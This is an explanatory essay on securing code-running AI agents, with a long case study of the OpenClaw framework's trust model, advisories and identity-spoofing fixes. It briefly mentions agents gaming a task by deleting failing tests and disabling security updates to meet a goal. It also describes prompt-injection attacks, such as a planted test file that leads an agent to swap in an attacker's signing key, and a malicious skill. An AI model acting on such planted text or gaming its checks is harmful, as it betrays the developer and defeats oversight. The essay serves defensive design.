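# Trust and Verification in the Security Design of AI Agents That Run Code

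## What a code-running agent is and what it has to trust

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like read a file, edit it, or fetch a web page. A code-running agent also has a tool that runs shell commands. It usually works under a person's own account on their computer, so it can reach their files and the online services they use from there.

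The model alone produces only text. The harness, which some projects call the runtime, is the conventional software around the model that does the rest. It passes a request to the model, performs any actions the answer requests, reports the results to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished (Joshi, 2026, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*).

In one ordinary task, a developer asks an agent by chat to fix the failing tests in a repository, a shared folder of source code with its history. Strangers wrote most of the code. The agent runs on the developer's work machine, which holds a token for the source-hosting service and keys to the company's cloud account, because the developer needs both every day.

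### The loop, step by step

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace the loop for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes orders through chat apps, and for three similar systems. Applied to the failing tests, it runs like this:

1. An event arrives. Here it is the chat message, though a timer or a call from another web service can also start the loop. A gateway, the part of the harness that faces outward, filters events by who may talk to the agent.
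2. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, stored memory, descriptions of the available tools and skills, the session so far, and the developer's message.
3. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The first call will probably ask to run the test suite.
4. The harness parses the call and carries it out.
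5. The harness appends the output to the context and sends the whole of it to the model again.

The last three steps repeat until the model stops requesting tool calls or the harness reaches its step limit. For example, one call reads a file named in the test output, the next edits it, and another runs the tests again. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent by one of its engineers.

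The developer's sentence is a small part of what the model reads. Codex puts tool definitions, a description of the permissions, instructions from several files and a note on the working directory before it. Some of that text can come from the repository, since many coding agents automatically load an instruction file that the project supplies. Text tends to stay in the context once it enters, because each new request to the model includes the earlier messages and tool outputs. Pirch and colleagues warn that planted text can also survive into later work when the harness shortens a long conversation or saves notes to memory.

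### Why permission belongs in the harness

The model has no direct access to the machine; the harness opens every file and runs every command in response to the model's replies. Joshi therefore treats each reply as "a request, not a decision". Software can refuse the request before the harness acts on it.

A rule in the prompt does not create such a point. Suppose the operator, the person who controls the installation, writes "never read the cloud keys" into the agent's standing instructions. That sentence reaches the model in the same stream of text as the strangers' comments and test output. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no internal division between data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything so far.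 The rule therefore only makes a bad tool call less likely. A check in the harness compares the requested path with a list and gives the same result whatever text came before. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness on this pattern, assumes that the attack on the model succeeds and the model does whatever the planted text says. Even then, the text cannot change which of the model's requests the harness allows.

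Better training makes models more reliable, but Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the guarantee it provides is statistical. If a monitor correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker will search for the remaining 1%, and can automate the search.

The harness is limited too, because it can inspect only the tool call. A request to read a named file is easy to check, but a shell command can do nearly anything, and its effects often can't be predicted from its text alone. Harnesses also don't always use their ability to restrict tool calls. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation, describes a hook that can block any tool call before it runs, but what the hook checks, if anything, depends on the installation. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the sandbox (the environment that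 limits what a program can reach) covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools from MCP servers, separate programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, have to enforce their own limits.

### Everyone and everything the task relies on

Joshi counts six kinds of input that enter a harness: the model's output, tool and web content, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts a turn while nobody is watching. Each crosses a trust boundary, a line where data or requests pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. The full list for the failing-tests task is longer because the task also depends on parts that people don't usually think of as input.

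| Party or input | What the task takes from it | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The sender and the chat service | The request, and the claim that the developer wrote it | Anyone who can post in the channel or take over the account |
| The operator's settings | Which senders count, which tools exist, which actions need approval | The operator, and any program that can write to the settings files |
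| Project configuration and instruction files | Build steps, guidance for agents, sometimes tool settings | Anyone whose changes enter the repository |
| Skills, plugins and MCP servers | Extra tools, and the text that describes them | Their publishers, again at every update |
| Comments, documentation, issue threads, test output | Clues to why the tests fail | Contributors, and anyone who can open an issue |
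| The project's code and its dependencies | The tests themselves, which have to run | Contributors, and the maintainers of every package the project uses |
| The model and its provider | The choice of each next tool call | The provider, and the author of any text in the context |
| The harness | A faithful context, and checks that work | Its developers, and anyone who can alter the installed copy |
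| The operating system and any sandbox | Limits on what a command can reach | The machine's administrator |
| Stored credentials | Perhaps the right to upload the fix | Any process that can read them can use them |
| Memory and other agents | Earlier conclusions | Whatever text earlier sessions took in |
| The person who approves unusual actions | Judgment | Whoever shapes the wording of the approval request |

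The project's code can do harm without any help from the model. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, a study of coding-agent permissions built around nearly the same task, note that the Python test runner pytest imports the project's own modules. Permission to run the tests therefore lets strangers' code run with whatever access the test process has. This risk would remain even if no text could mislead the model.

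Designers disagree about which inputs an agent should trust. Bouras and colleagues trust the user's request, the configured system prompt and the user's private settings, and distrust everything that comes from the repository or from a command's output. *Bounded Agents* (2026) is stricter. It treats all natural-language instructions, whatever their origin, as data that can never authorize an action. Authorization can come only from a signed record held by the surrounding infrastructure. The difference would matter if the developer pasted an error message from a public issue into the chat, because under the first scheme the agent would trust the stranger's words as if the developer had written them. The second scheme avoids this but requires an identity system and permissions that somebody has to define beforehand. It looks better suited to a company's fleet of agents than to one developer's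 laptop.

### Authority the task does not need

An agent fixing tests has access to the developer's cloud keys, even though nobody decided it should. It runs as the developer, and the operating system opens the key file for any of the developer's processes that names it. Permission that applies to whatever resource a program names, without a specific grant for that resource, is called ambient authority.

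The danger is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators gave it a licence to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler received the licence. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority on their behalf, though they lack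 that authority themselves. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a grant that both identifies a file and permits one kind of action on it.

In the repository, the agent is the deputy, and any contributor can do what Hardy's user did with the billing file. Bouras and colleagues imagine a planted test file that outputs an official-looking notice saying that a signing key has changed and the source code needs the new one. The new key belongs to the attacker, who could then forge logins. This is prompt injection, a term dating from 2022 for text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The agent's problem is broader than the one Hardy described, because his user typed a file name where the program expected one, while the contributor's text was only there for the agent to read. It is also harder to fix. Database programmers stopped the comparable attack on SQL, the language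 of database queries, by passing data separately from commands. David C doubts that any equivalent will exist for language models, calling them "inherently confusable". That doubt could prove wrong, but a platform that has to be safe today can't rely on a fix that doesn't exist yet.

Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) limit what a confused deputy can do. One is least privilege, which means that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". To fix the failing tests, the agent needs only to read and write one folder and run the test command. It doesn't need the cloud keys, and it needs the hosting token only if the request includes uploading the fix. But coding agents routinely inherit the files, credentials and network access of whoever installed them, as *From Attack Surface to Defense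 Architecture* (2026) observes.

The limit is harder to set than it was for older software. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare its permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that an agent's purpose is given in a sentence and can change with the next one. If the tests need a missing package, the smallest sufficient set of permissions grows to include a download, and a person or program has to decide whether that addition is legitimate.

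The other principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. A rule that stops the file-reading tool from opening the cloud keys achieves little if a shell command can print the same file. Bouras and colleagues report a gap of this sort in their own system, where search and listing commands can look at paths outside the folders that the reading tool may open. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to be sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check. In their 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give a similar warning that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" if a system evaluates permissions only at startup. For example, if a developer approves the test command in the morning and the agent fetches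 new commits at noon, the same command will then run different code.

### The part that has to work

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means that everything else depends on these components, whether or not they deserve that trust. *Kairos* (2026), a design that checks an agent's effects as they leave an isolated environment, includes the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine in its trusted computing base. It restates the classic requirements that such a monitor be tamper-proof, run every time and be small enough for people to validate. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) similarly includes the policy engine, the sandbox controls and the audit records, but excludes the language model, summarizers and heuristic classifiers.

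These bases can be large. The one in *L3M* includes the Linux kernel, the version-control program git and the model provider's interface. *Kairos* also assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. A design can therefore distrust everything the model outputs and still depend on the company that serves the model.

The boundary of the trusted computing base depends on which components could break the system's security by failing. If only an instruction in the prompt stops a stranger's comment from leading the agent to misuse the cloud keys, the model is part of that base, even if the architecture diagram shows it outside. Christodorescu and colleagues find that many AI-based systems rely on the model this way, and they suspect that nobody can build provable defenses for systems that do.

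### Four things a platform can verify

A verification-first design grants authority only after checking identity, origin, integrity or permission, and does the checking outside the model where possible. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a demanding version in which the system trusts outside models, tools and peer agents, and lets them influence the agent, only after it has measured them (in practice, computed a cryptographic fingerprint of their contents) and authenticated them.

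Identity concerns who sent a request. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a guard who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. For the chat message, the match might be on an account identifier that the chat service confirms. Origin concerns where an item came from, such as which publisher released a skill or which repository supplied a settings file. Origin is harder to establish for a sentence in the model's context, which has no reliable label, than for a script on a web page, which usually comes from an explicit address. Integrity concerns whether an item has changed since somebody reviewed it, and comparing fingerprints shows whether it has. Permission concerns whether the rules allow this action, on this resource, for this requester.

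Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An instruction from the developer's real account can point the agent at a repository that changed overnight. An unaltered skill from its real publisher can still steal credentials if the publisher designed it to.

All four checks can also pass on an action that nobody should take. In the case of the planted signing key, the developer did send the request, the repository is the one the developer named, its files match the latest commit, and the task permits editing source files. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that its guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Such actions can occur without an attacker. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to make tests pass can delete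 the failing tests without exceeding its permissions, and the developer will learn of it only by reading the changes.

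## Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written account of what a platform protects, from whom, and under what assumptions. Reviewers need one to distinguish security flaws from intended behavior. If an agent shows one user another user's chat history, that is a breach on a platform that promises to keep users' data separate, but expected behavior on a platform designed for one person, which makes no such promise.

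The threat model has to cover the assets, the parties, the inputs through which each party can reach the agent, what each attacker can do, which people and components the design trusts, and which threats it leaves to someone else. The parties and inputs are fairly easy to identify by following the agent's loop. The other entries require decisions, and platforms differ mostly in those decisions.

For the developer whose agent is fixing failing tests, the assets are the source code, the cloud keys, the hosting token, the developer's other files and accounts, and the logs that would show afterwards what the agent did. A short threat model might look like this:

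| Possible source of harm | Assumed power | Main assets at risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger in the chat channel | Can send messages, but can't log in as the developer | Everything the agent can reach | In scope: the gateway must refuse the message |
| A contributor to the repository | Controls the text the agent reads there and the code the tests run | Cloud keys, hosting token, source code | In scope: limit what the agent and the test process can reach |
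| The publisher of a skill or package | Can change its contents at any update | Whatever the process that loads it can reach | In scope: check it before loading |
| The model, misled or simply mistaken | Can request any tool call | Source code, other files, logs | In scope: the harness checks each call |
| A colleague who can message the agent | Can ask for anything the developer could | The developer's files and past sessions | Trusted; a colleague who isn't needs a separate installation |
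| Someone with administrator rights on the machine | Can alter the harness and read its memory | Everything | Out of scope: the company's IT team handles it |
| The model provider | Sees the context and produces the replies | Source code, any secret in the context | Trusted, under the company's contract |

Each in-scope row should lead to a claim that a tester could try to disprove, such as "A contributor who controls every file in the repository cannot make the cloud keys leave the machine." A claim like "The agent is safe with malicious repositories" is too vague to test. An out-of-scope row instead needs the name of whoever handles the risk.

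Records of past incidents help keep the attacker's assumed powers realistic. MITRE (2026), a US research organization, mapped early OpenClaw incidents to its catalogue of attack techniques and listed mitigations.

### One boundary around each gateway

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* gives each gateway a single trust boundary, which contains one operator or a team whose members trust one another. The maintainers do not support sharing a gateway among people who distrust each other, and tell them to run separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system users or on separate machines.

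Several rules follow from that choice:

- Anyone who can edit the gateway's settings counts as a trusted operator.
- Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares the agent's authority to use them.
- By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. A session's identifier only routes messages and proves nothing about permission.
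- Commands on the host machine run without an approval prompt unless the operator changes the setting.

A colleague on the developer's team who can message the agent can therefore have it read the developer's files. OpenClaw treats this as expected because the important decision was to let the colleague message the agent.

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* extends the same trust to plugins, which run inside the gateway process with all its privileges, and to the agent's memory files. Operators can turn on approval prompts to catch accidental commands, but the policy does not offer these prompts as a barrier between hostile users.

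The policy does not extend this trust to the language model, which it calls "not a trusted principal", and operators should assume that injected text can manipulate it. The maintainers advise deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and finally how to limit the damage a manipulated model could do. In their view, most failures happen when someone sends the agent a message and it complies, without any clever exploit.

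### Findings that OpenClaw closes

The trust model has a section called "Not vulnerabilities by design", which lists findings that the maintainers close without action. These include attacks that consist only of prompt injection and bypass no policy, authentication check or sandbox, claims that depend on hostile users sharing a gateway, complaints that one operator can read another's sessions, and reports that treat the session identifier as a password. The security policy also excludes exposure to the public internet, commands that run on the host because the sandbox is off, and attacks that first need write access to the settings or memory files. Weaker protection is also not considered a vulnerability if it results from an operator turning on an option whose name starts with "dangerous".

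Most of this is reasonable. When one person's agent runs commands for that person, nobody gains any authority. Separate permissions for each user inside a gateway would imply more protection than the software could provide, since an agent with an unrestricted shell on the host could bypass permissions that existed only in the gateway's own records. Separate machines are less convenient, but they do isolate users.

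The rule on prompt injection also has a practical basis. The maintainers accept a report once the injected text crosses a boundary, which usually means there is code to repair. A report that a model obeyed a planted sentence is much harder for them to act on, because blocking that sentence would not stop others like it.

They also have limited time. The project pays no bounties, and the policy demands vetted reports with reproduction steps and a demonstrated impact, citing the volume of AI-generated scanner findings as a reason. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 published advisories for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. A team handling that many needs some rule for what to set aside, and publishing them suggests that the project is willing to admit flaws.

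### Treating the agent as the attacker

Some designers begin the threat model with the agent instead of the people around it. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) splits the system into two processes. The process containing the model is fully untrusted, whatever the model's safety training, and has no access to files, the network or a shell. It can only propose actions to the other process, the engine, which validates them and carries them out.

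The attacker in Fokou's threat model can give the model any text, poison its memory, spread instructions from one agent to another, and send the validator requests crafted to fool or exhaust it. The attacker cannot run code on the host outside the agent system, change the engine, or tamper with the pipeline that delivers it. Other threat models would also benefit from listing what the attacker can and cannot do, because readers could then check whether those limits hold in a given deployment.

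*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a sandbox for coding agents on macOS, treats the whole agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox. It treats injected text and the model's own mistakes the same way, so the designer doesn't have to predict every way a model could go wrong. The design defends two boundaries. The one between the sandbox and the developer's machine is meant to protect the machine and any files the developer hasn't shared. The one between the sandbox and the network is meant to keep data from leaking out and to stop the agent from attacking other systems.

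This approach still doesn't protect what the agent needs for its work. A sandbox can keep the cloud keys away from the agent that fixes the tests, as long as nobody puts them inside. But the agent has to edit the source code, so it can still follow a planted notice and replace the signing key with an attacker's.

Fokou also excludes attacks in which the agent persuades its user to do the damage manually, although attackers have tried this. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a malicious skill that had the agent pass on installation instructions. A person who followed them would run the attacker's program outside all of OpenClaw's command checks.

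OpenClaw's maintainers and Fokou agree that nobody should trust the model, but they disagree about which restrictions should apply by default. In PARALLAX every action has to pass the validator, while an OpenClaw operator has to turn on the sandbox or approvals that would restrain a manipulated model. The two positions are compatible, since OpenClaw's rule concerns who may share an installation and Fokou's concerns what the model may do unchecked. A developer's laptop could use both, because it has one user and processes text from strangers every day.

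### What the advisories count

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied 470 security advisories about OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. An advisory describes a particular flaw, usually with its severity and fix. They sorted the advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw and compared the result with a snapshot from February.

| Location of the flaw | February | April | Share in April |
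|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway and the message channels account for 240 advisories, just over half. These parts control who gets access and what an admitted caller may do, so the flaws cluster around the boundary that OpenClaw does promise to defend in its trust model. The gateway also has the most serious advisories, with 7 rated critical and 47 high.

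The trust model describes a single boundary, but the code enforced it in many places. Each of 15 channel adapters, for instance, had its own way of recognizing a permitted sender, and several relied on names that senders could change. Suwansathit and colleagues see this as the main pattern in the collection, with each layer making its own trust decisions and no policy shared between them. Assumptions that were reasonable within one layer could then be unsafe in combination. Three flaws in the gateway and the process that runs commands on the host together let an attacker get from a model's tool call to running code on the machine.

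The shares depend on where researchers looked as well as on where the flaws were. Command policy, the part that filters commands by their text, had the largest share in the February snapshot, at 24.2%. By April it had dropped to third place, although it had gained 31 new advisories.

Some later passages of the paper also still use the February counts of 35 advisories for channels, 40 for the gateway and 7 for plugins and skills. Its breakdown of causes therefore describes the earlier subset. For example, it traces 13 of those 35 channel advisories to changeable sender names, but the same proportion may not hold for all 119.

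*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines complaints instead of advisories. The team, at York University in Canada, gathered more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's repository. Language models narrowed down the posts, and human reviewers then kept 342 reports (162 posts and 180 issues). In these, the team found 521 instances of weaknesses listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Access control made up 35.3% of them, exposure of sensitive data 18.4% and injection 16.7%.

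Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that any of these weaknesses was exploitable, and they present the figures as a snapshot of reported concerns. Reddit posts supplied 329 of the 521 instances, so the figures heavily reflect people's troubles with their own installations. This makes the study a useful complement to the advisories, because its access category includes exposed gateways and permissive defaults, which users evidently regard as security problems but OpenClaw's rules would often exclude.

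Flaws in permission checks were still turning up in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarizes the project's account of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. Recurring problems included losing permissions during multi-step requests and checking permission for one resource but then acting on a different one. OpenClaw has fixed all the actionable findings in releases 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS.

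### Why prompt injection looks small

Only 11 of the 470 advisories involve the model's context window, but that count is not enough to conclude that prompt injection is a minor problem compared with faulty sender checks.

OpenClaw closes reports that show only prompt injection, so such reports will rarely become advisories. For part of the study period, the rule was broader: OpenClaw excluded all prompt injection attacks in release 2026.2.22 and later narrowed the exclusion to those that bypass no other boundary.

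The way the flaws were sorted also hides some of the model's role in them. Suwansathit and colleagues classified each flaw by where the vulnerable operation took place. The path from a tool call to the host can begin with a manipulated model, but the flaws along it count toward the gateway and command execution. Advisories also describe specific defects that a specific change can fix. No release removes the model's tendency to follow planted text, so that weakness would not generate more advisories however often attackers exploited it.

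OpenClaw's own *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates direct prompt injection as high in likelihood and critical in impact, and makes it one of only three threats in the top priority class. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a page of advice for operators, warns that web pages, emails and pasted logs can carry hostile instructions even if only the operator can message the agent.

The York figure of 16.7% can't replace the missing number because its injection category mixes prompt injection with ordinary input validation failures, and the reports behind it are unconfirmed. The real share could be modest, but nobody can work it out without a count of the reports that OpenClaw closed. A designer can write the threat model without knowing the share. The contributor's ability to put text in front of the model belongs in the table because the agent reads the repository, no matter how many advisories mention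 that ability.

### When an exclusion is fair to users

Every threat model excludes some risks, and an exclusion is legitimate if the people who take on the risk know about it and can act on it. OpenClaw's rule on settings files mostly meets this standard. Someone who can already write to the developer's private folders could usually tamper with other programs there too, and no agent platform can fix that.

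Memory files are a harder case. The security policy gives the example of an attacker planting malicious content that a memory search later returns. It rules this out of scope because anyone who can edit those files has already crossed the operator boundary. But the agent also saves its own notes there, so it could record something from a stranger's comment in the repository and be misled by it in a later session, even if the stranger never had access to the files. A report of this would probably be rejected both as mere prompt injection and as an attack on trusted files. Each rule is reasonable separately, but together they leave a gap that the developer is unlikely to notice.

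OpenClaw's default settings widen the gap. The project counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it gets past a boundary such as a tool policy, a sandbox or an approval. On a default installation, the sandbox is off and host commands need no approval. If a planted comment leads the agent to run a command that sends the developer's cloud keys to a stranger, the attack may cross no boundary that the project recognizes, and the developer would then have no vulnerability to report under the published rules.

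The maintainers do document all this, and the operator can turn the sandbox on, but that helps only operators who read the right page. The security policy and the advice on prompt injection describe sandboxing as optional, whereas the diagram in OpenClaw's threat model labels the Docker sandbox as the default. On its Trust page, OpenClaw tells readers that "Nothing is out of scope", although the threat model refers them to the security policy and its long list of exclusions. Users also tend to leave optional protection off. Among the 68 users of various coding agents in an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox.

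The decision to exclude public exposure from the threat model is harder to judge. The maintainers plainly warn against such exposure, and a regular installation accepts connections only from its own machine. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, however, container images listen more widely by default, and operators have to pair them with authentication. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing instances, of which over 15,000 were open to attack through known flaws that let outsiders run code. These figures are second-hand, but even a fraction of them would mean that thousands of people run OpenClaw in a way its maintainers have ruled out. The exclusion limits what researchers should report but does not protect those people. Safer container defaults would help protect them, as would preventing OpenClaw from starting on a public address without authentication.

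New features can also invalidate an old assumption. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, describes shared sessions in which several people work with one agent, and a new sandbox for untrusted code that is off by default. Sharing fits the trust model as long as the participants trust one another. But a developer who invites a contractor to help with failing tests may think they are sharing only a conversation, when under OpenClaw's rules they are also sharing the agent's authority over the machine. The invitation screen is the place to explain this, because the developer can still decide not to invite the contractor.

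## Verifying who is giving the agent instructions

When a chat message asks an agent to fix failing tests, the harness has to establish whether the developer sent it before the model sees it. That takes four checks:

1. Authenticate the channel: confirm that the message came from the chat service and not from someone imitating it.
2. Identify the sender: compare the account identifier that the service reports with a list of permitted senders, or allowlist.
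3. Look up what the sender may ask for: someone who may talk to the agent may not be entitled to change its settings or approve its commands.
4. Bind the session to the sender: keep the conversation's history and approvals with that identity.

The order matters, because a correct allowlist achieves nothing if anyone can forge the message that names the sender.

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes one implementation. For direct messages, the operator can admit only listed senders, everyone, or nobody, or keep the default, under which the gateway ignores unknown senders until the operator approves them. In groups, the gateway applies its allowlists before it checks whether a message mentions the agent, so a stranger can't bypass them by replying to one of the agent's messages. Commands that control the agent can have their own allowlist. Without one, the channel's list applies,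 and if that list is empty, anyone in the channel can use the commands, whereas a design that fails closed would let nobody use them.

The GitLab Advisory Database describes a Slack handler that treated permission to message an agent as permission to give it commands. If the operator opened direct messages to everyone, any Slack user who could message the agent could run privileged commands.

Session binding is also weaker by default than a team might expect. OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one session, which lets a single user continue a conversation on another device. When several people use the agent, one person's messages become part of the context for another's request. OpenClaw can instead give each sender a separate session, and its security audit recommends this setting when it detects several people messaging the agent.

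These checks control who can start a turn, but the message can still include text from other people. If the developer replies to a stranger in a group chat, the model receives the quoted text by default, even though the stranger is not on the list. An operator can filter such text by sender.

### Names that people can change

Suwansathit and colleagues trace 13 early advisories to changeable sender names. In all 13, the software wrongly relied on the visible name to identify the account. The flaw appeared in the adapters for Telegram, Nextcloud Talk, Google Chat, Discord, Matrix, iMessage and several other services.

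Nextcloud Talk, the chat component of a self-hosted collaboration suite, sends each message with a permanent account ID and a display name that users can change freely. OpenClaw's adapter accepted a message if either field matched its list of permitted IDs, so anyone on the server could give the agent instructions by changing their display name to a permitted ID. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, although it affected only an optional plugin.

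Release 2026.2.6 of the plugin fixed the flaw by removing the display name from the matching function's inputs and "name" from the kinds of match it can return. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that any remaining code that expects a match by name now causes a compile-time error, which makes the mistake harder to reintroduce by accident.

Telegram gives each account a permanent numeric ID and lets its owner choose a username, which the owner can later give up and someone else can claim. OpenClaw's Telegram allowlist accepted both, so an operator who had listed a trusted contact by username might later have admitted a stranger. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) rates this flaw as moderate, probably because someone else must first claim the username. Since release 2026.2.14, OpenClaw has accepted only numeric IDs.

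The project had an automated test confirming that a sender listed by username could trigger the agent in a group. The test passed because the developers had intended this behavior as a convenience. The fix renamed the test and reversed the expected result, so it now checks that the gateway blocks the message. Before taking a passing test suite as evidence that the identity check is safe, a reviewer needs to check which field each test treats as proof of identity.

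Existing settings also needed repair, because dropping usernames would have locked out people whom operators had legitimately listed. A repair command looks up the numeric Telegram ID for each listed username and rewrites the entry. The advisory describes this as best-effort, and OpenClaw's security audit now warns about any entries that are still not numeric. Operators should also check the converted entries, because the lookup finds only the current holder of a username. If someone else has taken the username since it was listed, the repair would give that person lasting access.

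### Why the same error kept recurring

Each adapter's developer followed the conventions of one chat service, and the visible name was a tempting choice of identifier because operators see it in the chat and can type it into a settings file. Every affected service documents which identifiers are permanent, but OpenClaw had no shared code that made developers consider whether the one they chose was permanent. Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single identity function that every adapter would have to use, and argue that it would have prevented all 13 flaws.

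OpenClaw has since made permanent IDs the default, in a code change titled *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*. Operators who still want to match names must turn on an option whose name begins with "dangerously". OpenClaw's *Channel ingress API* goes further by having the adapter report facts from the chat service, such as the sender's permanent ID, while central code applies the allowlists and approvals. The interface is experimental, and channels are still migrating to it, according to OpenClaw's *Durable channel ingress*.

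The central code still relies on each adapter to label identifiers correctly. If an adapter labels a username as a permanent ID, the shared check will accept it. However, reviewers now inspect one short declaration instead of a whole matching routine. The right label is also not always obvious. For IRC, an older chat system, the project's documentation treats the combination of nickname, user name and host as the stable identity.

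Later flaws show that a shared check also has to cover rooms and button presses. The GitLab Advisory Database's *Nextcloud Talk room allowlist matched colliding room names* (2026) describes the same kind of error with rooms instead of people. The database's *Telegram interactive callbacks could skip commands.allowFrom* (2026) describes how pressing a button in a Telegram chat could mark the user as authorized before OpenClaw checked the list of people allowed to give commands. A shared identity function would not have helped there unless the code for buttons also called it.

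The list of permitted senders also needs protection. An advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let a client with ordinary write permission add or remove senders, which should have required administrator permission. Release 2026.3.24 fixed the flaw.

### Webhooks and local connections

Many chat services deliver messages by webhook, a web request that the service sends to an address on the operator's server. Anyone who learns the address can also send requests there and put any account ID in them. The usual protection is a signature, a code that the service computes from the message and a secret it shares with the gateway. The gateway repeats the computation and rejects the request if the codes differ. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone who holds the secret, but the gateway still relies on the service to report the right sender.

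Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories in which OpenClaw's adapters accepted webhooks without properly verifying them. The adapter for Telnyx, a telephone service, had no verification check, and the one for Telegram skipped the check when it shouldn't have. The adapter for Twilio, another telephone service, made an exception for local connections, which the project offered as a compatibility option for people using a free tunnelling service. This option let unauthenticated requests through, though OpenClaw's documentation called it only "less secure". The fix removed the option.

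The exception assumed that a request from the same machine must come from the operator. Computers reserve the loopback address for connections from a machine to itself. Tunnels and reverse proxies are programs that accept requests from the internet and forward them to another program, often on the same machine. A forwarded request can therefore appear local even when a stranger sent it from another machine.

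Programs on the operator's machine can also send requests that the operator didn't make. For example, code written by strangers in the repository's tests can open a local connection to the gateway. By early 2026, OpenClaw's setup wizard was generating an access token even for gateways that accept only local connections, so that local programs had to authenticate too. If the operator skipped the wizard, any local program could connect to the gateway without authenticating.

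A proxy can authenticate users and pass their identity to the gateway in a header, a labelled line at the start of the request. OpenClaw accepts such headers from Tailscale, a private networking service, and warns operators not to forward them from their own proxies. Anyone can write a header, so it proves an identity only if the proxy removes any identity header the sender supplied and nobody can reach the gateway without going through the proxy.

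### Pairing people and devices

Under OpenClaw's default policy, an unknown sender receives an eight-character code, and the gateway holds back the message until the operator approves the request. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel can have up to three pending requests. Approval adds the account to the allowlist, so the operator doesn't have to find and type an identifier, which was the inconvenience that made names attractive.

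The code links an approval to a particular request, but the operator still has to know who made the request. A colleague could, for example, read the code to the developer over the phone. The first approval deserves particular care because, if the installation has no owner yet, the approved sender becomes the owner, with access to privileged commands and approval prompts. Later approvals allow only direct messages. The limit on pending requests keeps strangers from flooding the operator, but three strangers could fill it and keep a colleague waiting.

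A device can offer stronger proof of identity than a chat account. Each device that joins the gateway holds a private key, and the gateway stores the matching public key so it can later confirm that the same device is connecting, whatever its network address. If a device asks for a broader role or more permissions, OpenClaw keeps the existing approval and creates a new request for the operator to review. A changed public key also requires a new approval.

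Manual approval is tedious for a team with many machines, and OpenClaw offers two automatic alternatives. One approves devices by network address, which has the same weakness as trusting local connections. It is off by default and covers only first-time requests from devices that run commands for the gateway and ask for no further permissions. The other, which is on by default, logs in to the device over SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, reads its key, and approves the device only if that key exactly matches the one in the pending request. An attacker would therefore need to control a key stored under the operator's account on a machine the gateway can already verify.

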